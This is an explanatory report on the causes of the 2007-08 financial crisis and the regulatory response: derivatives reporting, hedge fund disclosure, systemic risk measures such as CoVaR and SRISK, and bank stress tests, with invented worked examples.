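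The FSA also described "hard-wired procyclicality", meaning contract terms and rules that automatically amplify booms and slumps. One example is the haircut, the gap between the value of a security and the amount a lender will advance against it. The typical haircut on securities backed by pools of loans rose from 3% to 5% in April 2007 to 50% to 60% in August 2008. A firm holding £100 worth of these securities could borrow at least £95 against them in April 2007, but at most £50 in August 2008. If it had borrowed the full amount, it had to find at least £45, and if it sold the securities to do so, it helped to start the kind of fire sale described earlier.

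Investment funds that held mortgage securities had a similar problem. Many had promised to close down if their assets fell below a set value, so that the lenders with the safest claims would get their money back. This protected those lenders when one fund reached its limit, but when many funds did so together, they all tried to sell and buyers disappeared. The terms were written in the contracts, so someone could have seen the danger without secret information by asking what would happen if every firm followed them in the same month.

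The IMF held similar views about markets. In April 2006 it said that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk to a wider group of investors. Lamdany and Wagner blamed groupthink among macroeconomists who considered a crisis in a rich country unlikely and whose standard model included only rudimentary asset markets. The IMF encouraged other countries to copy American and British practice. In 2006 it told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more, and in 2007 it told Canada that its cautious banks earned less than American ones. Some of the "impediments" it wanted such countries to remove later helped to protect them.

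### Gaps between agencies

Britain had divided the work between the Bank of England and the FSA. The Bank concentrated on inflation, and the FSA on individual firms. The Bank also published good analysis of financial risks, but it led to no response. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, called the problem "underlap". The FSA had also put much of its most skilled staff's time into new international capital rules, which left less time for examining how banks funded themselves.

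Europe had the same gap on a larger scale. The de Larosière Group thought the failure of a single institution mattered less than the exposure of many institutions to the same risk factors, but European supervision put too much emphasis on individual firms and too little on the system. Other parts of the world had the same weakness, which the Group thought made it more serious. National supervisors were also reluctant to tell one another about problems at their own banks, and the committees in which they met had no legal power to make decisions. When Icelandic banks opened branches abroad, the host countries had few ways to challenge the Icelandic supervisor.

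Departments within the IMF worked separately. Lamdany and Wagner found that almost half of survey respondents in its country departments seldom or never used the IMF's own report on global financial stability.

The American evidence is less favourable to this explanation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found gaps in regulation, especially in privately traded derivatives and shadow banking (bank-like lending and borrowing by firms outside ordinary bank regulation). It also found that financial firms could choose their preferred regulator. But it rejected the claim that regulators had lacked the power to act. The Federal Reserve could have set national standards for mortgage lending, the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and regulators could have restrained Citigroup. In each case the responsible agency was clear, so a better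 division of labour would not have been enough.

### AIG's credit default swaps

A credit default swap is a contract, much like insurance, in which one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover the loss if a borrower or a security defaults. The buyer usually also wants collateral, cash or securities that the seller hands over in advance if a payout starts to look more likely. The American insurer AIG had sold many such contracts on mortgage-related securities.

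Suppose that an insurer has 20 in cash and sells protection to ten banks, each of which wants to cover securities worth 10 (these numbers are invented). The insurer must hand over collateral equal to any fall in the market value of the securities, and a further 1 per contract if a rating agency downgrades it:

| | Each bank's total claim | All ten banks' claims | Insurer's cash after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
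| At the start | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The securities fall by 15% | 1.5 | 15 | 5 |
| A rating agency downgrades the insurer | 2.5 | 25 | None, and it still owes 5 |

Each of the ten banks could check its own contract, see a claim of 2.5 on an insurer with 20 in cash, and record its securities as insured. But the claims total 25, so the insurer runs out of cash before any security has missed a payment. All ten banks lose their protection on the same day, just after the securities have fallen in value.

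AIG's contracts contained clauses of this kind. According to the FSA, when AIG's credit rating came under pressure in September 2008, the company had to find more collateral, which drained its cash and made it look even less creditworthy. Firms traded these contracts privately, so no exchange or clearing house had a list of what AIG had promised.

Neither the buyers nor the market could see the total claims on AIG, but AIG had every contract on its own books and could have added up the claims. It failed to do so, and according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, its senior managers did not know the contracts' terms and risks. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, could also have asked AIG for the total. It oversaw AIG's parent company because AIG owned a small savings bank, though the agency's main expertise was in mortgage lenders.

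The buyers may also have had too little reason to ask how many others held the same promise from AIG, since a buyer who expects the state to honour the contract has less need to know. HuffPost, reporting the commission's findings, wrote that Goldman Sachs collected $2.9 billion from AIG on a bet for its own account, and received most of the money after the government's rescue.

AIG's role in causing the crisis is disputed. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the commission, argued that the commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported. The de Larosière Group thought credit derivatives had played a significant role in triggering the crisis. The FSA noted that the swaps market had coped as intended when Lehman, a party to many contracts, failed, but warned that it might not cope the next time. Because the government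 rescued AIG, nobody knows how much damage its default would have done. The case is better evidence of how such an exposure can build up than of how much it contributed to the crisis.

### Warnings that led to no action

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. It pointed to the rapid growth of subprime lending, house prices that could not last, widespread reports of predatory loans, and the sharp rise in household debt. The commission disagreed with Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, who, according to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, had told it that regulators could never have anticipated the "perfect storm".

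Some warnings from within the IMF were more specific. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation might have made countries more vulnerable, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. That lending froze two years later. The IMF put the speech on its website, but Lamdany and Wagner found that it changed neither the IMF's work programme nor its main reports. Most of the people they asked said colleagues had thought the danger unlikely. Others said colleagues had objected to Rajan taking the lead on financial matters.

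A member of the IMF's board also had doubts, and in 2005 described the favourable outlook as "the calm before the storm". The report of April 2006 claimed that innovation had made the system more resilient, even though the management, many board members and most of the staff who reviewed it were unconvinced. That so many people inside the IMF doubted the theory weakens the explanation based on it. Several senior staff members said that expressing strong contrary views could ruin a career. Economists who worked on large countries also expected the management to side with those countries' governments in a disagreement. Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post Mortem Even the IMF Got It Wrong* reported that in 2011 the IMF's managing director called the institution's failure to warn clearly enough a "humbling fact".

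Between 2004 and 2007 the American authorities repeatedly declined to let the IMF do a full assessment of their financial system. An assessment might not have helped, since an IMF team that returned to Britain in 2006 noticed that banks relied increasingly on market funding and that subprime lending was growing, but still described the banking system as one of the strongest among advanced economies.

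The de Larosière Group said many people had commented that imbalances were growing and investors were underpricing risk, but no mechanism existed to turn these assessments into action. It wanted a formal check on whether each warning had led to a response. It also admitted that most of the early warnings had been feeble.

Many people saw warning signs in house prices, household debt and falling lending standards, but far fewer saw how a fall in house prices could bring down the financial system. The commission found that senior officials had debated the housing bubble without recognising this danger. When two Bear Stearns funds collapsed in the summer of 2007, officials thought them "relatively unique", although many other funds had the same exposure. Inaction convincingly explains the mortgage lending, which regulators had the evidence and the power to restrain. It explains the chain of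 failures in September 2008 less convincingly, because much of the information about who owed what to whom was not available in one place.

Inquiries also tend to focus on the warnings that came true. In those years the IMF warned most about a sudden collapse of the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. A government required to act on the IMF's most prominent warning would have prepared for the wrong event. The de Larosière Group argued that uncertainty about whether a boom is a bubble does not justify doing nothing. That is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, but harder to defend for measures that would cut off credit to thousands of businesses.

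### Weak supervision, incentives and housing policy

Some explanations of the crisis don't require a system-wide view. The simplest is that supervisors did their ordinary job badly. The de Larosière Group named Northern Rock, the German bank IKB and Fortis as cases of poor supervision. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that American regulators often rated firms safe and sound until just before they collapsed.

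In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of supervisors from several large economies, published a report comparing big international firms. The firms that had come through the early months of the crisis best had shared information quickly between departments and tested the value of complex securities for themselves. A second report, in October 2009, found that many firms could not add up their own exposures because their computer systems were too fragmented. Better supervision of each firm could have corrected such faults. But comparing firms can only explain why some lost more than others, not why so many got into trouble together.

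The FSA argued that the lack of a system-wide view was far more important than any particular mistake in supervising a firm. The agency had supervised Northern Rock, so it was not an impartial judge of how much its own mistakes had mattered. But countries with quite different supervisors suffered the same kind of losses, which supports its argument.

Incentives are another explanation. A lender that planned to sell a mortgage at once had little reason to check whether the borrower could repay. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they issued, and could shop around for a better rating. Pay schemes rewarded quick profits. All the inquiries into banking accepted some of this. However, the FSA pointed out that many top managers, including those at Lehman, had much of their own money in their firms' shares, yet seemed no more aware of the danger. Poor incentives probably explain the conduct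 of mortgage brokers and traders better than that of chief executives, who often believed in what they were doing.

Wallison's dissent gave a primary role to decades of government policy promoting home ownership. The de Larosière Group agreed that political pressure on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support lending to poorer households had made things worse. But American housing policy doesn't explain the large housing bubbles in Britain, Ireland and Spain. The Group put more weight on low interest rates and plentiful credit around the world.

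The other three Republican members, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, criticised the majority for listing everything that had gone wrong. "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis," they wrote, according to PropertyCasualty360. The criticism also applies to the European inquiries, which described many failures and could not test what would have happened without each of them. The three dissenters offered a shorter list of essential causes, including what they called a common shock, in which firms with no connection to one another failed at about the same time because they had made similar bets on housing.

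## The data and measures that supervisors built

To anticipate a common shock, a supervisor has to know which firms have made the same bet and how large those bets are in total. In September 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report every privately traded derivative to a central database. Governments have since begun collecting other data, and economists have devised formulas meant to warn of shocks using such data or share prices.

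### One swap, from two firms to a supervisor

Suppose a Dutch pension fund wants protection against falling interest rates and agrees a ten-year interest rate swap with a French bank. The bank will pay a fixed rate on €100 million, and the fund will pay the short-term market rate, which varies. The swap gains value for the fund if rates fall and loses value if they rise, in which case the fund may have to hand collateral to the bank.

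If one firm lists a trading partner as Lehman Brothers International and another lists it as LBIE, nobody can add up what that partner owes without checking by hand. The legal entity identifier (LEI) avoids this problem by giving each legal entity a 20-character code that is unique worldwide. The G20 endorsed it in 2012. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, counted over 1.4 million entities with a code in its progress review (FSB, 2019). GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, reported more than 3.1 million active codes by the end of June 2026 in its *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026).

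The code identifies a company but not always its owner. A large banking group may have hundreds of subsidiaries with separate codes, so a supervisor who wants the group's total needs to know which companies own which. The FSB found that too few entities had supplied this information. Companies are also supposed to confirm their details every year to renew their codes, but GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a renewal rate of only 57.1%. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but its details may be out of date.

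Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU's derivatives law, the fund and the bank must each report the swap by the end of the next business day. The report has about 200 fields, including both firms' LEIs, a code for this particular trade, the type of product, the €100 million, the fixed rate, the end date, the swap's current market value and any collateral. The firms send their reports to a trade repository, a company that keeps a database of trades for the authorities. The next steps appear in ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator. In outline:

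1. The repository checks each report and rejects those with missing or impossible entries.
2. It pairs the two reports by looking for the same trade code and the same two firms.
3. It compares the paired reports field by field. If the bank has entered a fixed rate of 2.5% and the fund 2.05%, the firms have to find out which is wrong.
4. At the end of each day it updates its list of open trades and passes this to the authorities.

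In 2025 the list for the whole EU had about 35 million records, and 53 million new or updated records arrived on an average day.

A supervisor can use the list to add up one bank's swaps, or to find every fund that would have to hand over collateral if interest rates rose. ESMA staff did such a calculation for funds that hold swaps to match pension promises in sterling. They combined the swap reports with data on the funds' other assets and borrowing, then revalued each swap after a series of rate rises. No fund could have done this from its own books. National supervisors also checked the derivatives data almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023.

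The system is less certain to catch another AIG. The invented insurer in the previous section had 20 in cash and owed 2.5 to each of ten banks. Anyone with all ten reports could add the claims up to 25, but would need another source to learn that the insurer had only 20. One authority also might not receive all ten reports. EMIR covers trades in which at least one party is in the EU, so if the insurer and four of the banks were American, European authorities would see claims of 15 and might think 20 was enough. Within the EU, ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's body for system-wide risk, can see all the reported trades, while a national supervisor sees only those that involve the firms and markets it oversees.

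### Unmatched reports

EMIR reporting began in 2014. ESMA's first disclosure of matching rates, made after a freedom of information request, showed that repositories had properly matched 40% of swap reports, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. A report may be unmatched because the other firm failed to report, or because someone mistyped the trade code and made one trade look like two. The supervisor's total is then wrong, and it isn't clear whether it is too high or too low.

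The data have improved. ESMA found that the share of unpaired reports fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. That fall overstates the improvement, because the mid-2024 figure was inflated by firms' recent switch to a new reporting format. About 10% of the records still lacked a valuation, down from more than 25% earlier in 2025. Without a valuation, a supervisor can see that a swap on €100 million exists but not who is losing money on it. The European Central Bank's financial stability staff still regard poor data as a serious obstacle to using the reports.

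Fines for bad reporting have been small compared with the cost of reporting. National authorities in the EU imposed €90,000 in fines for breaches of the EMIR reporting rules in 2024, down from €342,705 the year before. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) estimates that reporting under EMIR and two related laws costs firms between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year, a wide range because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey in three different ways. The public authorities that answered a separate survey spend about €19 million a year handling the same reports. The two sums aren't fully comparable, but even the low estimate for firms is about 50 times what those authorities spend.

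In July 2026 ESMA recommended merging the three sets of rules so that firms report each trade once, in one format. It expects this to cut firms' annual costs by 22% to 24%. It also wants to ease reporting sooner for companies outside finance, which are about 55% of those that must report but account for less than 10% of trades. When such a company trades with a financial firm, the financial firm would report for both, as it already does for smaller companies, and the repositories would stop reconciling the two sides.

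Reconciliation is one of the largest costs, but it is also a check on the data. ESMA rejected a complete move to one-sided reporting because two independent reports help authorities find errors and gaps. If one firm fills in both sides, however, the two reports will match even when they are wrong, and ESMA accepts that firms' own controls would then matter more. Wider delegation and the single format both need changes to EU law, so for now, when two financial firms trade, each normally still reports its own side.

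### Hedge funds and Form PF

Hedge funds are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people, and many borrow heavily. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required their managers to report to the authorities, which led to Form PF. On this confidential form, managers tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) how much their funds have borrowed and what they are exposed to.

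Unlike the European swap reports, Form PF is a periodic summary. The largest hedge fund managers file within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and most others file once a year. A supervisor may therefore learn only in late August what a fund held at the end of June, whereas the forced selling among computer-driven funds in August 2007 was over within days. Since December 2023, large managers have also had to report certain emergencies, such as extreme losses, within 72 hours, but the selling may have started by then. Family offices, which invest one family's fortune, generally don't file, and one, Archegos, caused several banks heavy losses in 2021.

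In February 2024 the two agencies adopted a fuller version of the form, partly to correct errors and partly to record funds' exposures more completely. No manager has yet had to use it. The agencies first set a date of March 2025, then moved it to June 2025, October 2025 and October 2026. CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) moved it again, to July 2027. After the delay to October 2026, the SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the agency was postponing the changes "as long as it takes – to undo them", according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*.

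The agencies now propose to reduce the number of filers. Chmiel (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*, reports that about 1,700 managers would no longer file and 390 hedge fund managers would file once a year instead of every quarter. Exempting small funds is reasonable if the worry is that one of them might fail, but it is riskier if many of them hold the same assets and might sell together. The agencies also acknowledged that if markets are disrupted before July 2027, they will not have the information in the new form.

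### Shared data and the Office of Financial Research

Some gaps in the data lie between countries. In 2009 the G20 asked the IMF and the FSB to identify which data had been missing, and their Data Gaps Initiative began with 20 recommendations. It produced a common template on which the largest international banks report their biggest exposures and sources of funding. Supervisors in participating countries share these reports under strict confidentiality through a hub run by the BIS. A second phase ended in 2021. The current phase, which G20 leaders welcomed in 2022, has 14 recommendations and deals mainly with climate change, household wealth, financial technology and access to private data, so much of its work has moved away from what banks owe one another.

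The United States tried to combine its agencies' data by creating the Office of Financial Research, also under the Dodd-Frank Act. The office is part of the Treasury and serves the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members include the main financial regulators. It collects data, promotes common standards such as the LEI, and publishes measures of financial stress. Its largest recent success concerns repo, in which a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, usually within days. This is in effect a short-term loan with the security as collateral. According to the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, regulators could already observe about $7 trillion of repo, and a new collection has added over $5 trillion that firms had arranged privately with each other. Regulators first got data on that part of the market well over a decade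 after a loss of short-term funding brought down Bear Stearns.

The office has since shrunk from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 at the end of September (GARP, 2026). Under the budget document, it would have the equivalent of 72 full-time staff in 2026 and 2027, and its spending would fall from $100.5 million in 2025 to $62 million in 2027. Government Executive (2026) reported that managers announced further layoffs in March 2026, and that the cuts don't reduce the government's deficit because fees on large financial institutions pay for the office. The office has closed the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a platform it had designed for all the council's agencies to work on data together. It keeps an internal system for its analysts, and it continues to update its public gauges and answer the council's requests.

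Confidentiality makes these gaps harder to close. Firms want to keep their positions secret from rivals, and a leak that a bank was short of funds could start a run. But economists outside the agencies can't test a measure on data they aren't allowed to see. Two French economists, Jean-Edouard Colliard and Christophe Pérignon, told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2016) that no existing method captured all the risk in a system, and that researchers could hardly develop one without access to the data.

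### CoVaR

Many researchers instead used share prices, which are public and change every day. The number of proposed measures grew quickly, and de Bandt, Héam and colleagues (2013) grouped them into four categories in their survey, *Measuring Systemic Risk in a post-crisis world*.

Value at risk describes one portfolio on its own. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed calculating the whole financial system's VaR given that one bank is in distress, and called the result CoVaR. Dimitriadis and Hoga (2022), in *Dynamic CoVaR Modeling*, define it as a large quantile of the system's losses under that condition. At a probability of 99%, with distress meaning that the bank's loss equals its own VaR:

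**Probability (system's loss is no more than CoVaR, given that the bank's loss equals its VaR) = 99%**

To isolate what the distress adds, Adrian and Brunnermeier subtracted the same figure for a day when the bank's result is typical:

**ΔCoVaR = CoVaR with the bank in distress − CoVaR with the bank in its normal state**

In an invented example, the daily losses of the bank and the system both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The system's ordinary 99% VaR is then 2.3%. The other figures depend on how closely the two move together:

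| Correlation | CoVaR, bank in distress | CoVaR, bank in normal state | ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |

ΔCoVaR rises steadily with the correlation, but CoVaR rises and then falls. At a correlation of 1, the bank's loss determines the system's loss exactly, leaving no uncertainty to add. A bank that always moves with the system therefore gets the same CoVaR as one whose losses are unrelated to the system's. *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (2012) proved that with normally distributed losses the decline begins at a correlation of about 0.71, and found the same kind of fault in other models. The paper compares the original with a modified CoVaR that avoids this fault by treating a bank as distressed when its loss is at least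 as large as its VaR.

ΔCoVaR also doesn't distinguish a bank that causes losses at other banks from one that loses money at the same time as them. If house prices fall and every bank loses money, each will have a high ΔCoVaR even if none caused the others' losses. This makes ΔCoVaR useful to a supervisor looking for common exposures, but a poor basis for charging a particular bank for the damage it causes.

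### SRISK

SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed it, and New York University publishes regular estimates. The formula is:

**SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W**

- D is the bank's debt, as recorded in its accounts.
- W is the market value of the bank's shares today.
- k is the share of its assets that the bank should be able to cover with its own equity, often 8%.
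- LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the proportion of W that shareholders could expect to lose in a crisis. A common definition of a crisis is a 40% fall in the stock market over six months.

Take an invented bank with D of 900, W of 100, k of 8% and LRMES of 40%:

SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.60 × 100 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8

One can also get this result without the formula. Today the bank's shares are worth 100 and its debt is 900, so it needs 8% of 1,000, which is 80, and has 100. In the crisis the shares fall to 60 while the debt stays at 900, so the assets are worth 960. The bank then needs 8% of 960, which is 76.8, or 16.8 more than it has.

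A bank with a surplus has a negative SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle count as zero when they add up the shortfalls of all banks. This avoids the mistake, described earlier, of letting one bank's surplus cover another's losses.

The result depends on today's share price. If investors become more optimistic and W rises to 140, with the same debt and the same LRMES, SRISK falls to 72 − 77.3, or about −5. The shortfall has disappeared, although the bank may hold the same loans. LRMES comes from past prices, so a long calm period can lower it as well.

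### The score for globally important banks

The Basel Committee uses accounting data instead. Its score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system, and supervisors use it to set extra capital requirements. It has 13 indicators in five categories, each worth a fifth of the total:

- size
- interconnectedness, meaning debts to and claims on other financial firms
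- substitutability, meaning payments and other services that customers would struggle to replace
- complexity, such as the volume of derivatives
- cross-border activity

For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's total in size, 4% in interconnectedness, 8% in substitutability, 5% in complexity and 2% in cross-border activity. The committee caps substitutability at 5%, so the average is (3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 5 = 3.8%. It converts this to hundredths of a percentage point, which gives a score of 380. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list of globally important banks.

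The score is easy to check, and a bank can see what would lower it, so the score is also easy to manipulate. Because it used year-end figures, banks had a reason to shrink for a few days in December, and in March 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year. A more basic limitation is that the score consists of shares of a total, so no score would change if every bank in the sample doubled its lending, derivatives and debts to other banks. Crockett saw the same weakness in comparing banks with their peers.

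### Tests against 2008

The Basel score didn't exist before the crisis and isn't meant to predict failures. The price-based measures have a track record from that period, because researchers can calculate them from prices at the time.

Brownlees and Engle reported that SRISK placed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to the system's shortfall as early as the first quarter of 2005. All five later failed, needed rescue or came under severe pressure. A supervisor with that list would have known which firms to watch, but not when they would get into trouble. A much simpler list, based on size and debt relative to equity, might also have included these firms.

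Adrian and Brunnermeier tested whether a bank's leverage, size and reliance on short-term funding could predict its later ΔCoVaR. A forecast using data up to the end of 2006 would have explained more than a third of the ΔCoVaR they measured during the crisis. That is a respectable result for a forecast from pre-crisis data, but predicting a bank's ΔCoVaR isn't the same as predicting whether it will fail.

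Other tests used marginal expected shortfall (MES), which is used to calculate SRISK and measures the average loss on a bank's shares on the stock market's worst days. Viral Acharya and three co-authors found that American financial firms with a higher MES in the year to June 2007 then lost more of their market value by the end of 2008. Julien Idier, Gildas Lamé and Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier (2014) compared MES with ordinary accounting figures for 65 large American banks. They found that measures such as the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets better predicted which banks' shares would lose most in the crisis.

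Economists designed all these measures during or after the crisis, so the tests of them benefit from hindsight, as the tests of the IMF's new warning indicators did.

### Estimation error and disagreement

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2012) found in *Dealing with systematic risk when we measure it badly* that the leading methods could neither estimate one bank's contribution to systemic risk precisely nor rank banks reliably. This is partly because disasters are rare. In four years of trading, or about 1,000 days, a bank's loss exceeds its 99% VaR on about ten days. The 99% CoVaR describes the system on the worst 1% of those ten days, which is a tenth of a day. Nobody can observe this, so the estimate depends on a statistical model that extrapolates from milder days. A few extreme losses can also change the result a lot, and *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) treats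 the size of that effect as an open question.

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2016) argued in *Can we prove a bank guilty of creating systemic risk?* that, because higher capital requirements impose costs on a bank, a regulator should ideally be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the bank creates systemic risk. They found that estimation error alone prevented such proof in the two leading models they examined. A supervisor needs much less certainty to decide which bank to inspect first than to impose costs on one. But the same economists found, in *Model risk of risk models*, that different models agree fairly well in calm markets and diverge in a crisis, when a supervisor would most need a clear answer.

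Sylvain Benoit, Gilbert Colletaz, Christophe Hurlin and Pérignon compared the main measures in a 2013 paper and found that they identified different banks as the most dangerous. The rankings were also much like those produced by sorting banks by the riskiness of their shares or the size of their debts. Some of this follows from the arithmetic. If a bank's shares tend to fall by 1.5% whenever the market falls by 1%, they will fall by an average of 6% on days when the market falls by an average of 4%. MES is therefore just the bank's sensitivity to the market multiplied by the same 4% for every bank. With SRISK, debt can easily outweigh that sensitivity. A bank with D of 900, W of 60 and an LRMES of only 20% has a SRISK of 27.8, compared with 16.8 for the bank above, although its shares would lose half as much in a crisis.

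The resemblance means that the measures add less than you would expect from their formulas. It doesn't make them wrong, since large banks with a lot of debt probably are more dangerous. A bank's sensitivity to the stock market also reveals little about why it would lose money, or whether the loss would reach others through shared assets, debts or funding.

*Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2017) reviews the wider literature and finds a gap between two approaches. Some researchers use confidential data to study one source of risk at a time, which leads to targeted but complicated rules. Others use market data to produce a single number that is not directly tied to any theory of how crises happen. Supervisors have access to much of the confidential data, but the unmatched swap reports and delayed hedge fund forms show that they don't have a complete set to combine.

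Danielsson and colleagues concluded in 2012 that a regulator who knew every bank's true contribution to systemic risk would base capital requirements on it, but that one who measures it badly does better with a simple leverage ratio. A leverage ratio would have picked up the rise in leverage from about 2003, which the FSA later found that measures based on value at risk had missed. But it does not show whether two banks hold the same mortgage securities or different ones.

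## Stress tests and what they leave out

A stress test is a calculation of what a severe hypothetical scenario would do to a firm or a system. The measures in the previous section rely on past prices or current accounts, so most of them look reassuring after a few quiet years. Even during a boom, a supervisor running a stress test can assume a deep recession.

### One bank's test, step by step

The supervisor first writes a scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and share prices in each quarter of the next two or three years. The next step is to project what the bank would lose and earn. For an invented bank, the losses might be:

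| | Amount | Share lost in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 400 | 3% | 12 |
| Business loans | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Credit card loans | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Total | 800 | | 45 |

Over the same period the bank would earn 27 after running costs, so it would lose 18 overall, and its capital would fall from 66 to 48.

The supervisor divides the remaining capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less, and compares the result with a minimum. If mortgages count at half their value and other loans in full, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 600, and its capital ratio falls from 11% to 8%. The bank would stay above the international minimum of 4.5% for common equity tier 1 (CET1), a strict measure of capital that consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits.

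The supervisor then publishes the results and makes weak banks act on them. American rules use the projected fall to set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. A bank with a projected fall of 3 percentage points must hold 4.5% plus 3%, plus enough to cover a year's planned dividends. The largest banks must hold more. A bank that drops below its total requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

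### The American test of 2009

In February 2009, when investors didn't know which large American banks were solvent, three federal agencies began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies (companies that own banks). Ben Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) noted that these companies held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. Over 150 examiners, economists and accountants worked on the review.

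The agencies used a baseline scenario and a more adverse one. In the adverse scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, while house prices fell by 22% and then by another 7%. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), published on 7 May, the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over the two years in this scenario. Based on their accounts at the end of 2008, they needed another $185 billion of capital. Asset sales, new capital and early profits had already covered $110 billion of this, so ten firms had to find the remaining $75 billion within six months.

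Investors bought billions of dollars of new shares in Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley the day after the results came out. Of the ten firms that needed more capital, all but GMAC, a car finance company, filled their gaps without more government money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short, but learned something from the size of the gaps.

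It is hard to say how much of the recovery the test caused. Markets had started to improve in mid-March, and the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise themselves, according to a review by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Investors may have trusted that promise more than the test's projections. The scenario also proved less extreme than intended, since unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009.

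### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act made the American test permanent, and Britain and the EU now run their own. The latest full tests differ in who does the projections and what follows from them:

| | United States, 2026 | Britain, 2025 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 32 | 7 | 64 |
| Who projects the losses | The Federal Reserve, with its own models | The banks, with adjustments by the Bank of England | The banks, under common rules, with checks by supervisors |
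| Fall in CET1 ratio | 1.6 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 11.2% | 11.0% | About 12% |
| Use of the results | Sets the stress capital buffer, but not in 2026 | Helps set capital buffers | Informs supervisors' guidance to each bank, with no pass mark |

Each authority wrote its own scenario, so the falls in capital can't be used to rank the three banking systems. In the American scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of almost $708 billion, yet the fall in capital was the smallest in any of its tests since 2020. The fall in the 2025 test was 1.8 points, although that test covered only 22 banks.

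Part of the explanation is that banks had just had a good year. The Federal Reserve's models project higher interest income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. That higher income and the scenario's path of interest rates improved the 2026 result by about half a point, which more than offset larger loan losses. So the models can make banks look stronger in good times, as value at risk does, even though the Federal Reserve designs the scenario to be harsher when the economy is strong.

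The 2026 results also had no effect on capital requirements. In February the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, while it considers comments on changes to its models. It has also proposed averaging each bank's results over two years so that requirements change less from year to year.

### Shared losses and missing reactions

Large banks ran stress tests before 2009, but each chose its own scenarios. Suppose one bank estimated its losses if unemployment reached 10%, and another estimated its losses if commercial property prices fell by a third. Adding the two estimates would be meaningless. If all the banks assume the same recession, a supervisor can add up their losses and see whether one kind of loan causes losses at many of them, a shared exposure that no bank would find in its own test.

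Even so, adding up each bank's separate losses leaves out the losses banks would cause one another. The scenario sets the fall in asset prices in advance, regardless of how much the banks sell. The American and EU tests also assume that each bank's balance sheet stays roughly the same size. The tests therefore leave out the fire sales described earlier.

Stress tests also leave out funding runs. They measure losses that build up over two or three years, but lenders and depositors can withdraw their money within days, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

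### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

Central banks have tried to model these reactions in stress tests, but it is hard to write equations for how hundreds of firms would behave in a panic. In 2023 the Bank of England began asking firms what they would do. Its system-wide exploratory scenario involved about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties (companies that stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it).

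Two recent episodes had shown the need for it. In March 2020, many investors rushed to raise cash. In 2022, a jump in interest rates hit liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to hold British government bonds (gilts) partly with borrowed money. LDI funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks.

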